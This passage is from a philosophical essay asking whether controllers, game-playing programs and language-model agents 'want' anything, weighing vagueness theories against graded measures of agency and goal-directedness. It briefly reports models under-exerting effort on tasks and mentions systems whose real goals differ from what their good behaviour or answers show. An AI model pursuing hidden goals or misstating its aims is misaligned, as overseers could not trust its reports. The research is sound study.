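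The appeal to ordinary talk works for "it does and it doesn't", but not for the sentence about neighbouring controllers, because nobody would say, even hesitantly, that controller 500 wants something and controller 501 doesn't.

### The ends of the scale

The degrees of truth rise gradually, but they change abruptly where they first rise above 0 and where they reach 1. It is completely false that controller 200 wants anything and very slightly true that controller 201 does. Theories with only three values (true, false and indeterminate) have sharper changes at both ends of the borderline area. But even with infinitely many values, there is a last controller that does not want anything to any degree, and a new stepwise argument can begin there.

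The degree theorist could use a curve that flattens out towards 0 and 1 without reaching them. On one such curve, centred on controller 500, "controller 0 wants something" is true to degree 0.0002. Mark Sainsbury, a critic of degree theories, thinks that falling under a vague word is less like fitting into a pigeonhole than like feeling the pull of a magnetic pole, which suits this kind of curve. But the curve makes it very slightly true that a bare thermostat wants something, and presumably that a stone does too. Anyone who agrees with Bennett that some things fall below the scale entirely should reject the curve.

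Smith can instead use his cloud of interpretations again. The rise begins at controller 200 on some interpretations and at 225 on others, so there is no fact about exactly where it begins. Others call this higher-order vagueness, but Smith regards it as a different phenomenon from vagueness. It could also be unclear which interpretations belong to the cloud, but that might matter less here, because neighbouring interpretations assign a sentence only slightly different degrees of truth.

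A single scale also implies that we can rank any two machines. The numbered series makes this look easy because the engineer never turns a dial back down. Suppose she copies controller 800 and sets the copy's learning rate to 0. The copy immediately stops heating an empty house, but it learns nothing. Controller 600 learns, but it keeps heating an empty house for six evenings. On the reward theory, controller 600 is the better candidate for wanting something, while on Sterelny's view the copy is.

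Calling them equal doesn't work either. If they were exactly equal, raising controller 600's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.21 should put it ahead, but it is hard to believe that so small a change could decide which is ahead. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and we may be unable to say which is redder. Smith uses many interpretations, so controller 600 can be ahead on some and the copy on others, which is impossible in a theory that assigns one number to each sentence.

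### Scoring agents against devices

The degree theorist wouldn't need to invent numbers for how true it is that each machine wants something if an existing measure supplied them. The obvious candidates are the several graded measures of agency that researchers have proposed, mostly with AI systems in mind.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which responds to each situation in a fixed way, or as an agent, which chooses whatever best serves some goal. Both descriptions allow for occasional errors. They give the two descriptions equal probability at first, then use Bayes' rule to update on how well each predicts the system's behaviour.

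The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described either as a device that responded only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons.

- A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1.
- A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still almost certainly an agent.
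- A triangle that ran in circles was almost certainly a device.
- A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a probability of 0.92 of being a device, though neither description predicted it well.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. A probability based on these descriptions would presumably be near 0.5, which the even scale gives to controller 500, not controller 0. They think that the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo strongly invites the intentional stance, even when it merely reacts to the board, because saying that it wants to win is much easier than listing its weights. The measure depends on how simple the descriptions are, so a machine with little machinery for wanting can score highly.

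A probability is also the wrong sort of number to use as a degree of truth. Suppose that every evening the agent description predicts a controller's choice twice as well as the device description does. After one evening the probability that the controller is an agent is 0.67, and after ten it is 0.999. The observer has become more confident, but the degree to which the controller wants something hasn't changed. If "controller 500 wants something" is half true, watching the controller for longer should not make it any truer.

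### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. They consider a family of model mice that pursue the cheese with varying reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse:

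- goal-directedness = average log-probability of the mouse's choices on the best model − average log-probability on a random guess

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. The maximum rises with the number of choices and options, so the maximum for ten such choices is 6.9.

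We could divide the score by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, but that number would not be a degree of truth. The 80% mouse would get about 0.28, although it goes to the cheese four times out of five and plainly wants cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese would score as highly as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention this and explain how to give such behaviour a negative score instead.

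If the goal is a room at 65°F and the only choice is whether to heat, even the bare thermostat (controller 0) gets the maximum score, because it takes the better option every time.

Neighbouring controllers can also get completely different scores. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the family is at home on a new machine's first evening, and the goal is to heat the house only if somebody is there. Controller 741 always makes the right choice, and scores 0.69. Controller 740 heats the house either way, so it is right half the time and scores 0. This rules the measure out as a degree of truth on Smith's theory, which requires very similar machines to be very similar in how true it is that they want something. (If we measured each machine against whichever goal suits it best, both would score 0.69, because controller 740 perfectly pursues a warm house whether or not anybody is in it.)

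MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical systems can get very different scores. They recommend treating a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals, not as the amount of goal-directedness in the system. In one experiment, they gave programs a target in a simulated grid. When they made the target larger, the score of a program that behaved perfectly fell, because an easy target gives weaker evidence that the program is aiming at it, though the program is no less able to aim.

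Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid where every path leads into a black hole. Moving at random gets the mouse to the hole as well as any other strategy, and whether it counts as pursuing the hole depends on how we model the case. They also ask how a measure could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants cheese only if it comes with olives. When two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

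Degree theorists could accept that conclusion, since Smith already allows many acceptable sets of numbers. But every acceptable set has to get the clear cases right, and a score that gives controller 0 the maximum value does not.

### Profiles and ratios

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does not try to produce a single number. He describes an agent by its position on five dimensions:

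- goal-directedness, which is aiming at certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances
- autonomy, which is acting without somebody else's prompting and learning from the world
- efficacy, which is affecting the world without help
- planning over long periods
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons that the system can reflect on.

"A has higher agency than B" is true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and ahead on at least one. This rule ranks controller 800 above controller 600. It does not rank controller 600 against the copy of controller 800 that cannot learn, because each is ahead on a different dimension.

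These degrees measure how much machinery a system has. Dung holds that every agent must have at least minimal goal-directedness, which includes having wants, and he thinks even bacteria have this because they reliably avoid harmful substances. So he could say it is completely true that a bacterium wants to avoid them, even though it scores very low as an agent. To get a degree of truth from his profile, someone would have to decide how much each dimension counts towards wanting. The same problem is why the degree of truth for controller 500 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

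In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin places systems on a scale of "persuadability" by how much prediction and control we gain from a way of dealing with them, relative to the effort and knowledge we put in. Suppose an engineer wants a controller to use the electric heater. She has to open up controller 200 and change a factory setting. She can train controller 400 by withholding its points for a few evenings, and controller 800 will switch if its gauge shows an empty gas tank.

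Levin comes closest to treating such a measure as the truth about wanting. He thinks we should stop putting quotation marks around mental words, because "it knows" and "it 'knows'" differ only in how useful it will be to model the thing as having knowledge. But he accepts that the estimates depend on the observer. If the engineer loses her screwdriver, training becomes the best way to change controller 400, but that does not make it any truer that the controller wants something.

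### Graded measures by 2026

More recent work has added scales without turning any of them into a degree of truth. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that agency comes in degrees and calls for exact definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let us measure them in an AI system. In the meantime it suggests a stand-in, the time horizon, which is the hardest level of task at which a system still succeeds about half the time. This measures performance without defining a goal, so we cannot use it to judge how nearly a system meets the conditions for having one.

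*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against judging a system's goals by performance alone. A capable system with the wrong goals may still behave well, because good behaviour helps it achieve them. This is a reason to look inside a system to find out what it wants, but it does not settle how much of a goal the system must have before it wants anything.

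Some scales have deliberate cut-offs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that scores a system's sense of purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed behaviour across different settings. The scores feed into levels that serve as thresholds for managing risk. Regulators may well need thresholds, but at some point on the scale a tiny difference between two systems will put their scores a whole point apart.

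*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, gives agency both a threshold and degrees. To count as an agent, a system must have five elements (perception, intent, a sense of what matters, constraint and feedback), each "at least in part". Above this minimum, agency is a matter of how fully each element is present. The stepwise argument can still be applied to the question of how small a part is enough.

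## Judging intermediate controllers and AI agents

Someone who has to say whether a particular machine wants anything may know little more than that its maker calls it "adaptive" or "intelligent". She may be unsure because she doesn't know how the machine works, because she doesn't know what wanting requires, or because "wants" is vague. Epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theory deal only with vagueness, so a sensible procedure leaves them until the end:

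1. Describe the mechanism without words such as "wants" or "tries". Say what the machine measures, what it stores, what it changes as a result, and which of these affect what it does.
2. Find the clear cases nearest to it, one that wants nothing and one that wants something.
3. Ask whether a proposed line, such as learning from reward, separates the machine from either clear case, and whether the line has any support besides a wish to put this machine on one side of it.
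4. If the machine still lies between the clear cases, apply one of the three replies to vagueness.

Controllers 200 and 800 from the numbered series can serve as the clear cases. People who dispute these cases, such as Levin or Searle, will need others and may judge the machines below differently.

### A kiln controller that tunes itself

Many industrial controllers adjust their own settings while they run. Suppose each unit of fuel makes a kiln 10 degrees hotter, and the controller supplies 10 units for every degree the kiln is below its target. If the target is 1,000 degrees above room temperature, the kiln settles slightly short of it, at 990, as the car with cruise control does. Dirt then builds up in the burner until a unit of fuel adds only 5 degrees, and the kiln settles at 980. A self-tuning controller compares its recent changes in fuel with the changes in temperature that followed,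 calculates that the kiln's response has halved, and doubles its gain to 20 units per degree. The kiln returns to 990.

The machine learns in a sense, but only a fact about the kiln, much as controller 200 keeps a record of the room's temperature. It awards itself no points, so the line at controller 201 puts it on the same side as controller 200. It has only one response, so it lacks the separate goal that Sterelny requires. One rule with an adjustable multiplier covers everything it does, so it doesn't meet Bennett's condition either. Its estimate of the kiln's response is a tiny predictive model, but the machine never uses it to compare courses of action. If controller 200 wants nothing, neither does this machine, and we don't need a theory of vagueness to reach that conclusion.

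A small change in the design could alter the verdict. A controller could instead raise its gain slightly for one hour, lower it slightly for the next, and keep whichever setting held the kiln closer to the target. This machine repeats what has worked, so under the reward theory it arguably wants something, but it still fails Sterelny's condition. A manufacturer could describe both designs as self-tuning, which is why the procedure starts with the mechanism.

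### A game-player that learns from points

A program can learn to play a maze game by trial and error. For each situation, it stores a score for every possible move. It makes the move with the highest score, then adjusts that score according to the points that follow, using the same rule as controllers 201 to 400. Dung calls this habitual control, as opposed to goal-directed control. Psychologists test for this distinction by devaluing a rat's food.

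The program's scores are in effect forecasts of future points, though it never predicts what will happen next. It can therefore learn to fetch a key that earns no points, because the key opens a room full of coins. Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, counts this learned sensitivity to later rewards as a minimal kind of planning.

Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a coin worth 10 points and turning right leads to a gem worth 5, and then a rule change makes coins worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program turns left seven more times before its score for turning left drops below 5, just as controller 300 tries the blocked burner seven times. If the program stores a separate score for each junction, it also has to unlearn the coin at each of the others.

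In the numbered series, the program is closest to controller 400, which learns at the full rate but neither predicts nor takes account of an outcome's current value. The program belongs with controller 800 under the reward theory and with controller 200 under Sterelny's condition. Dung takes a middle position, that habitual control shows preferences between states of the world, but in a less demanding sense than goal-directed control does. The reward theory's dividing line and Sterelny's each have independent support, so unless somebody can show that one is better, the program is a borderline case and we need a way to deal with vagueness.

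Developers often switch off a program's learning once it plays well. The frozen program still makes the moves that its earlier results taught it, so it meets Dretske's condition. But points no longer change anything in it, so on the reward theory it presumably stopped wanting anything when its learning stopped, even though it plays just as well. Language models usually run in this frozen state too.

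### A game-player that predicts and plans

A third program contains a model of the same game. For each sequence of moves, it predicts the resulting positions and adds up their values, then makes the first move of the best sequence. If its developers set a coin's value to 0, it turns right at the next junction without relearning. In this respect it is like controller 800, and none of the lines drawn by theories of learning or of goals separates the two. So if controller 800 wants something, this program does too.

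Butlin argues that such programs even act for reasons, since they represent and act on facts that, given their goals, count in favour of their actions. Dung's stricter notion would probably exclude them, since they cannot reflect on their reasons. The verdict does not depend on who is right, because a dog can want its dinner without reflecting on why.

*Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract that builds on a late suggestion of Dennett's, challenges the clear case itself. It proposes that genuine desires must be made of simpler desires in a system's parts. It contrasts a typical company, which still aims at profit when it replaces an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals shift when members join or leave because they come from what the members want. On this view, the Go program AlphaGo has a complex model of the game but a goal as "thin" as a traditional thermostat's, and the same may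 be true of modern language models.

This proposal doesn't separate the planning program from controller 800, because no part of controller 800 wants anything either. Someone who accepts the proposal should run the procedure again with an animal as the upper clear case. The comparison with the club suggests that goals can be more or less deeply built into a system. It is a weaker reason to deny that shallow goals are goals, since the company does seem to pursue profit.

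Many game-playing programs also plan less purely than this. They look a certain number of moves ahead and rely on learned estimates of the positions beyond that. Suppose a program looks five moves ahead and learned its estimates when coins, now worthless, still had value. It may head for a coin eight moves away, then turn aside when the coin is within five moves. Such a program mixes habit with planning, like the controllers between 600 and 800, and is a borderline case on any account that requires substantial planning.

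### The three replies compared

Of the three main examples, only the program that learns from points without predicting needs a reply to vagueness.

| Reply | What is the case | What people can know | What further evidence could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | The program wants something or it wants nothing, and exactly one of these is true | That one of them is true, but not which | If desire is a natural kind, scientists might find the line. Otherwise, more facts about the program won't help |
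| Supervaluationism | "It wants something" is neither true nor false, but "it wants something or it doesn't" is true | That it is a borderline case, which leaves nothing further to find out | A discovery about desire could rule out some sharpenings, and the rest might then agree |
| Degree theory | "It wants something" is partly true (about 0.33 on the even scale) | That it is truer than for the kiln controller and less true than for the planner, but not an exact figure | A better account of desire could change how much learning and planning count, and so change the degree |

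On all three replies, the kiln controller wants nothing and the planning program wants something, given the clear cases. On all three, someone who has read the whole program also can't settle the question by reading it again.

### From a single answer to a working agent

The numbered series begins with a thermostat, but many of the systems that now lead people to ask whether machines want things began as language models. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Suppose an engineer builds 601 systems around the same language model and labels them L0 to L600.

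| Systems | What varies | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 to L200 | actions the system may take before it has to answer | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| L201 to L400 | words of notes that it keeps for later tasks | 0 | 2,000 | 10 |
| L401 to L600 | rate of continued training, as a share of the rate before release | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

Suppose somebody asks each system to repair a program that fails its tests. L0 suggests a likely fault based on patterns in its training text. L1 can run the tests once before it answers. L2 is the first that can run the tests and then change the program based on the results, which is feedback control. L200 can repeat this loop many times, until the tests pass. A thermostat has feedback control from the start, but in this series it appears only after the systems already have many other abilities.

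Systems up to L200 keep nothing from one task to the next. L201 can keep ten words, such as "The tests pass only on Linux, so use that machine." It could also use those ten words to record a goal, such as making the tests run in under a minute, and resume work on it the next day. So this step is too large for a sorites argument, even though ten words look like a small addition. The engineer could fix this by letting each system read its notes on only a fraction of its tasks and raising that fraction gradually from one system to the next.

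From L401 onwards, the system receives a reward whenever the tests pass, and small changes to the model make the successful behaviour more likely. This resembles the step from controller 200 to controller 201, except that all of the systems learned from reward before release, so L401 is the first to resume learning. Even L0 may qualify on Dretske's condition, while on the reward theory the important change probably comes at L401.

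The engineer might also be varying the wrong things. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls it a common mistake to treat agency as the sum of components such as a model, memory, tools, planning and a feedback loop. A system could have all of them and still store facts without any sense of when they matter. The paper's example is an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The signals don't determine which should come first. If agency depends on this kind of judgement, two thousand words of notes may bring a system no nearer to it, just as a higher price brings a thermostat no nearer to wanting. But the paper doesn't show that judgement can't improve gradually. If it can, the engineer could build a series that varies judgement instead.

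### A first case that people dispute

The upward argument about language models would have to start from the premise that L0 wants nothing, and some philosophers deny this.

Dung counts a large enough language model as having a goal in the minimal sense, because we can best predict its behavior by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, even without consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist could therefore accept that L0 wants something without thinking that it resembles a person.

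It would help to start with a program that counts which word most often follows each word in a single book, since hardly anybody thinks such a program wants anything. The engineer could then add text and computing power until she reaches L0. But the downward argument needs a system that clearly wants something, and L600 is a disputed example. People who deny that language models can have desires usually say the same about agents built from them.

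In the heap puzzle, everyone agrees about the two ends, and the only question is how the middle connects them. There is no such agreement about wanting, so the stepwise argument can show at most that accepting some views commits someone to others. For example, if L600 wants something and no small step matters, then L0 wants something too. A critic can accept that conditional and still reject both its antecedent and its consequent.

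### Prediction before any lasting goal

In the numbered series, a machine has a fixed target long before it can predict anything, but the order is reversed for the language models. L0 can predict a very wide range of things, from the next line of a program to how a quarrel will end, but it has no goal that lasts beyond its answer.

Predicting text includes predicting what people want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example on its Alignment Science Blog in which a model continues a story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic says that continuing the story requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of Linda, David and the story's implied author.

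A language model can represent David's desire for the job without wanting the job, as a novelist can. This makes L0 harder to classify than any of the controllers. Controller 800 represents a warm room as worth 10 points, and that representation guides its own choices, whereas a language model's representation of David's ambition guides what David does in the story, and the model may drop it when the story ends. If developers train the model to speak as a helpful assistant, it is unclear whether the model wants to help or only represents a character who does.

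The parts also come in a different order here, so we cannot carry a proposed line over from the numbered series by its controller number. If wanting begins where prediction begins, the line falls at controller 401 in the numbered series but before L0 in this one. A proposed line therefore has to be a condition, such as acting on what outcomes are now worth, and we have to check where each series first meets it. It is also hard to rank L0 against controller 200, because L0 is far ahead on prediction but behind on persistence.

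### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that some language agents have desires. A language agent combines a language model with other programs that help it interact with an environment. In the paper's main example, the researcher Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a simulated character an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents consider their goals when they decide whether to pay attention to something new. On an account that ties desire to dispositions, whether an agent has desires depends on whether all of its dispositions are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists reach a similar result, because wanting to hold a party naturally explains what the agent does.

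According to the PhilPeople abstract of Butlin's *The Agency in Language Agents*, it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. It is as if a man decided everything by asking a novelist what someone who wanted a party would do next. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin nonetheless accepts that many language agents are genuine agents. This does not settle whether they have desires, since even a thermostat is an agent in Russell and Norvig's classification.

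Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious than *AI Wellbeing*. They think it natural for an interpretationist to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan. But they give three reasons for doubt:

- The user sets the agent's goals.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent has no lasting beliefs.
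- Training produces shallow tendencies that shift with the wording of a prompt. Original training, later adjustments, hidden instructions and the user's request all pull on behaviour at once, without a clear order of priority.

The fact that an agent's goals come from its users seems a weak reason to deny that it wants anything, because a goal's origin doesn't settle whether a system now has the goal. Evolution gave us thirst, and we still want water. L200 starts from a blank slate but L400 doesn't, and some agents already keep notes between sessions. The shallowness of an agent's tendencies matters more, because it affects whether one description of the agent's goals predicts its behaviour in new situations. People also have conflicting desires, but their wants don't usually change when somebody rephrases a question.

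Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because what it says differs from what it believes.

If we answer that there are many agents, we have to ask which thing does the wanting, whereas with a controller there is only one box to consider. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He says that these entities have quasi-desires, which means only that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had desires, whether or not the desires are genuine. *On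 and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as saying that if interpretivism is correct, language models plausibly do have beliefs and desires. The stepwise argument still applies to quasi-desires, because how well an interpretation has to fit is also vague.

Language models simulate characters that at least appear to have stable personalities. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that these characters exist only in the user's mind, partly because several copies of a model may contribute to one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the opposite view is plausible. Birch's point about copies does not seem decisive. If the engineer replaced controller 800's computer every night with an identical one with the same stored numbers, few accounts of wanting would imply that this changed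 whether the controller wants anything.

Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states belong to copies of a model, to conversations or to something else. They also complain that researchers use "role play" in different and possibly contradictory ways when explaining a model's behaviour, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that an apparent desire is only part of a role.

Other philosophers deny that language models have the states in question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT 4o lacks emotions and typical human beliefs and desires. Neither claim directly contradicts the view that a coding agent wants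 the tests to pass. A cat wants to be let out, even though it has no intentions about the meanings of words and may lack typical human desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a position closer to the middle, recommending more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires.

### Tests of goal-directedness

Experiments can't decide between these positions by themselves, but they can show how consistently a system pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is, so they compared its result on a task with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

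- goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two randomly chosen blocks would average 15 cm. The model's measurements were inaccurate, so it needed to measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well it could estimate a block's height. If its estimates were good enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers averaged 16 cm, it would score (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

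Most of the models fell short of a full score. All of them measured each block fewer times when this was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably take several measurements of each block, and then went ahead with one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models came out in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one where their tower kept falling down and they could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. (Companies have since released much stronger models, so these particular scores reveal little about the agents of 2026.)

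A low score is not evidence that a model wants nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only for pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals. A high score isn't evidence of wanting either, because a working thermostat would also score high by making full use of its very limited abilities.

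*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether a model treats something as a means to its goal or as a goal in itself. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a square in a grid, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. A model with no preference would have taken it about half the time.

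The useless key resembles the sugar that psychologists devalue for rats. A creature that cared about the key only as a way through the door would ignore it once the door was gone, and the model did so in 83% of runs. The other runs look more like habit, perhaps from the many stories and games in its training text in which keys are important. The comparison isn't exact, because the model had not first learned in these grids that the key was valuable and then discovered that it no longer was. On this evidence, the model resembles the mixed game-player more than a pure planner or creature of habit.

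The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move in the wrong direction could be a sensible step towards a goal whose location the model has wrong.

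It is easier to confirm that a model contains a map of a grid than that it contains a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit together with the system's other beliefs, occur across different subjects, and help to produce what the system does. Desires have no counterpart to the first condition, because a desire to reach a square isn't false just because the model hasn't reached it yet. Researchers can compare a supposed map with the real grid, but they have to check a supposed desire mainly against behaviour.

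### What research can settle

The engineer has read every dial on controller 500, and the only remaining uncertainty is about the word "wants" and what wanting requires. Goldstein and Levinstein say that we have "perfect internal access" to a language model, which is true in the sense that researchers who have the model can read every number in it. But GPT-OSS-20B contains about 20 billion numbers, and nobody assigned them separate jobs as the engineer did with the six dials. For systems like L300, people have not finished describing the mechanism, which is the first stage of the procedure.

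Much of the current doubt about language models is therefore ordinary ignorance that research can reduce. If a stable wish to please the user lies behind a model's varying answers, researchers should be able to predict its behaviour across many prompts from that one goal, but not if each conversation produces a separate agent. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more such experiments, for example on how a model's strategy in a game changes with the wording of its instructions. Researchers could also look for an internal state that represents the tests passing, weaken it, and see whether the agent keeps working.

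Anyone who calls L300 a borderline case today may be mistaking ignorance of how it works for vagueness. It might turn out to be more like the kiln controller, or more like the planner, than we think. This mistake matters most for supervaluationists and degree theorists, because they would be saying that there is no plain yes or no when there might be one. An epistemicist could make the opposite mistake and expect a complete account of the model's workings to reveal the line.

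Research on the model alone would not settle what wanting requires, either. If the reward theory and *Desire homuncularism* disagree about L600, they may still disagree when L600 is better described. Evidence about people and other animals could help, for example by showing whether the states that drive learning from reward are the same ones that move us to act.

Vagueness would remain even after all this. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that there may be "no determinate fact" about how closely a system's processing must match our ordinary picture of the mind before it counts as representing anything. They note that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of the conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them much more fully. Suppose researchers tested L300 on thousands of differently worded prompts, found that it pursued the same goal in 60% of them, and explained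 exactly why it didn't in the rest. Even with nothing left to discover about L300, people who agreed on what wanting requires could still disagree about whether 60% was enough.
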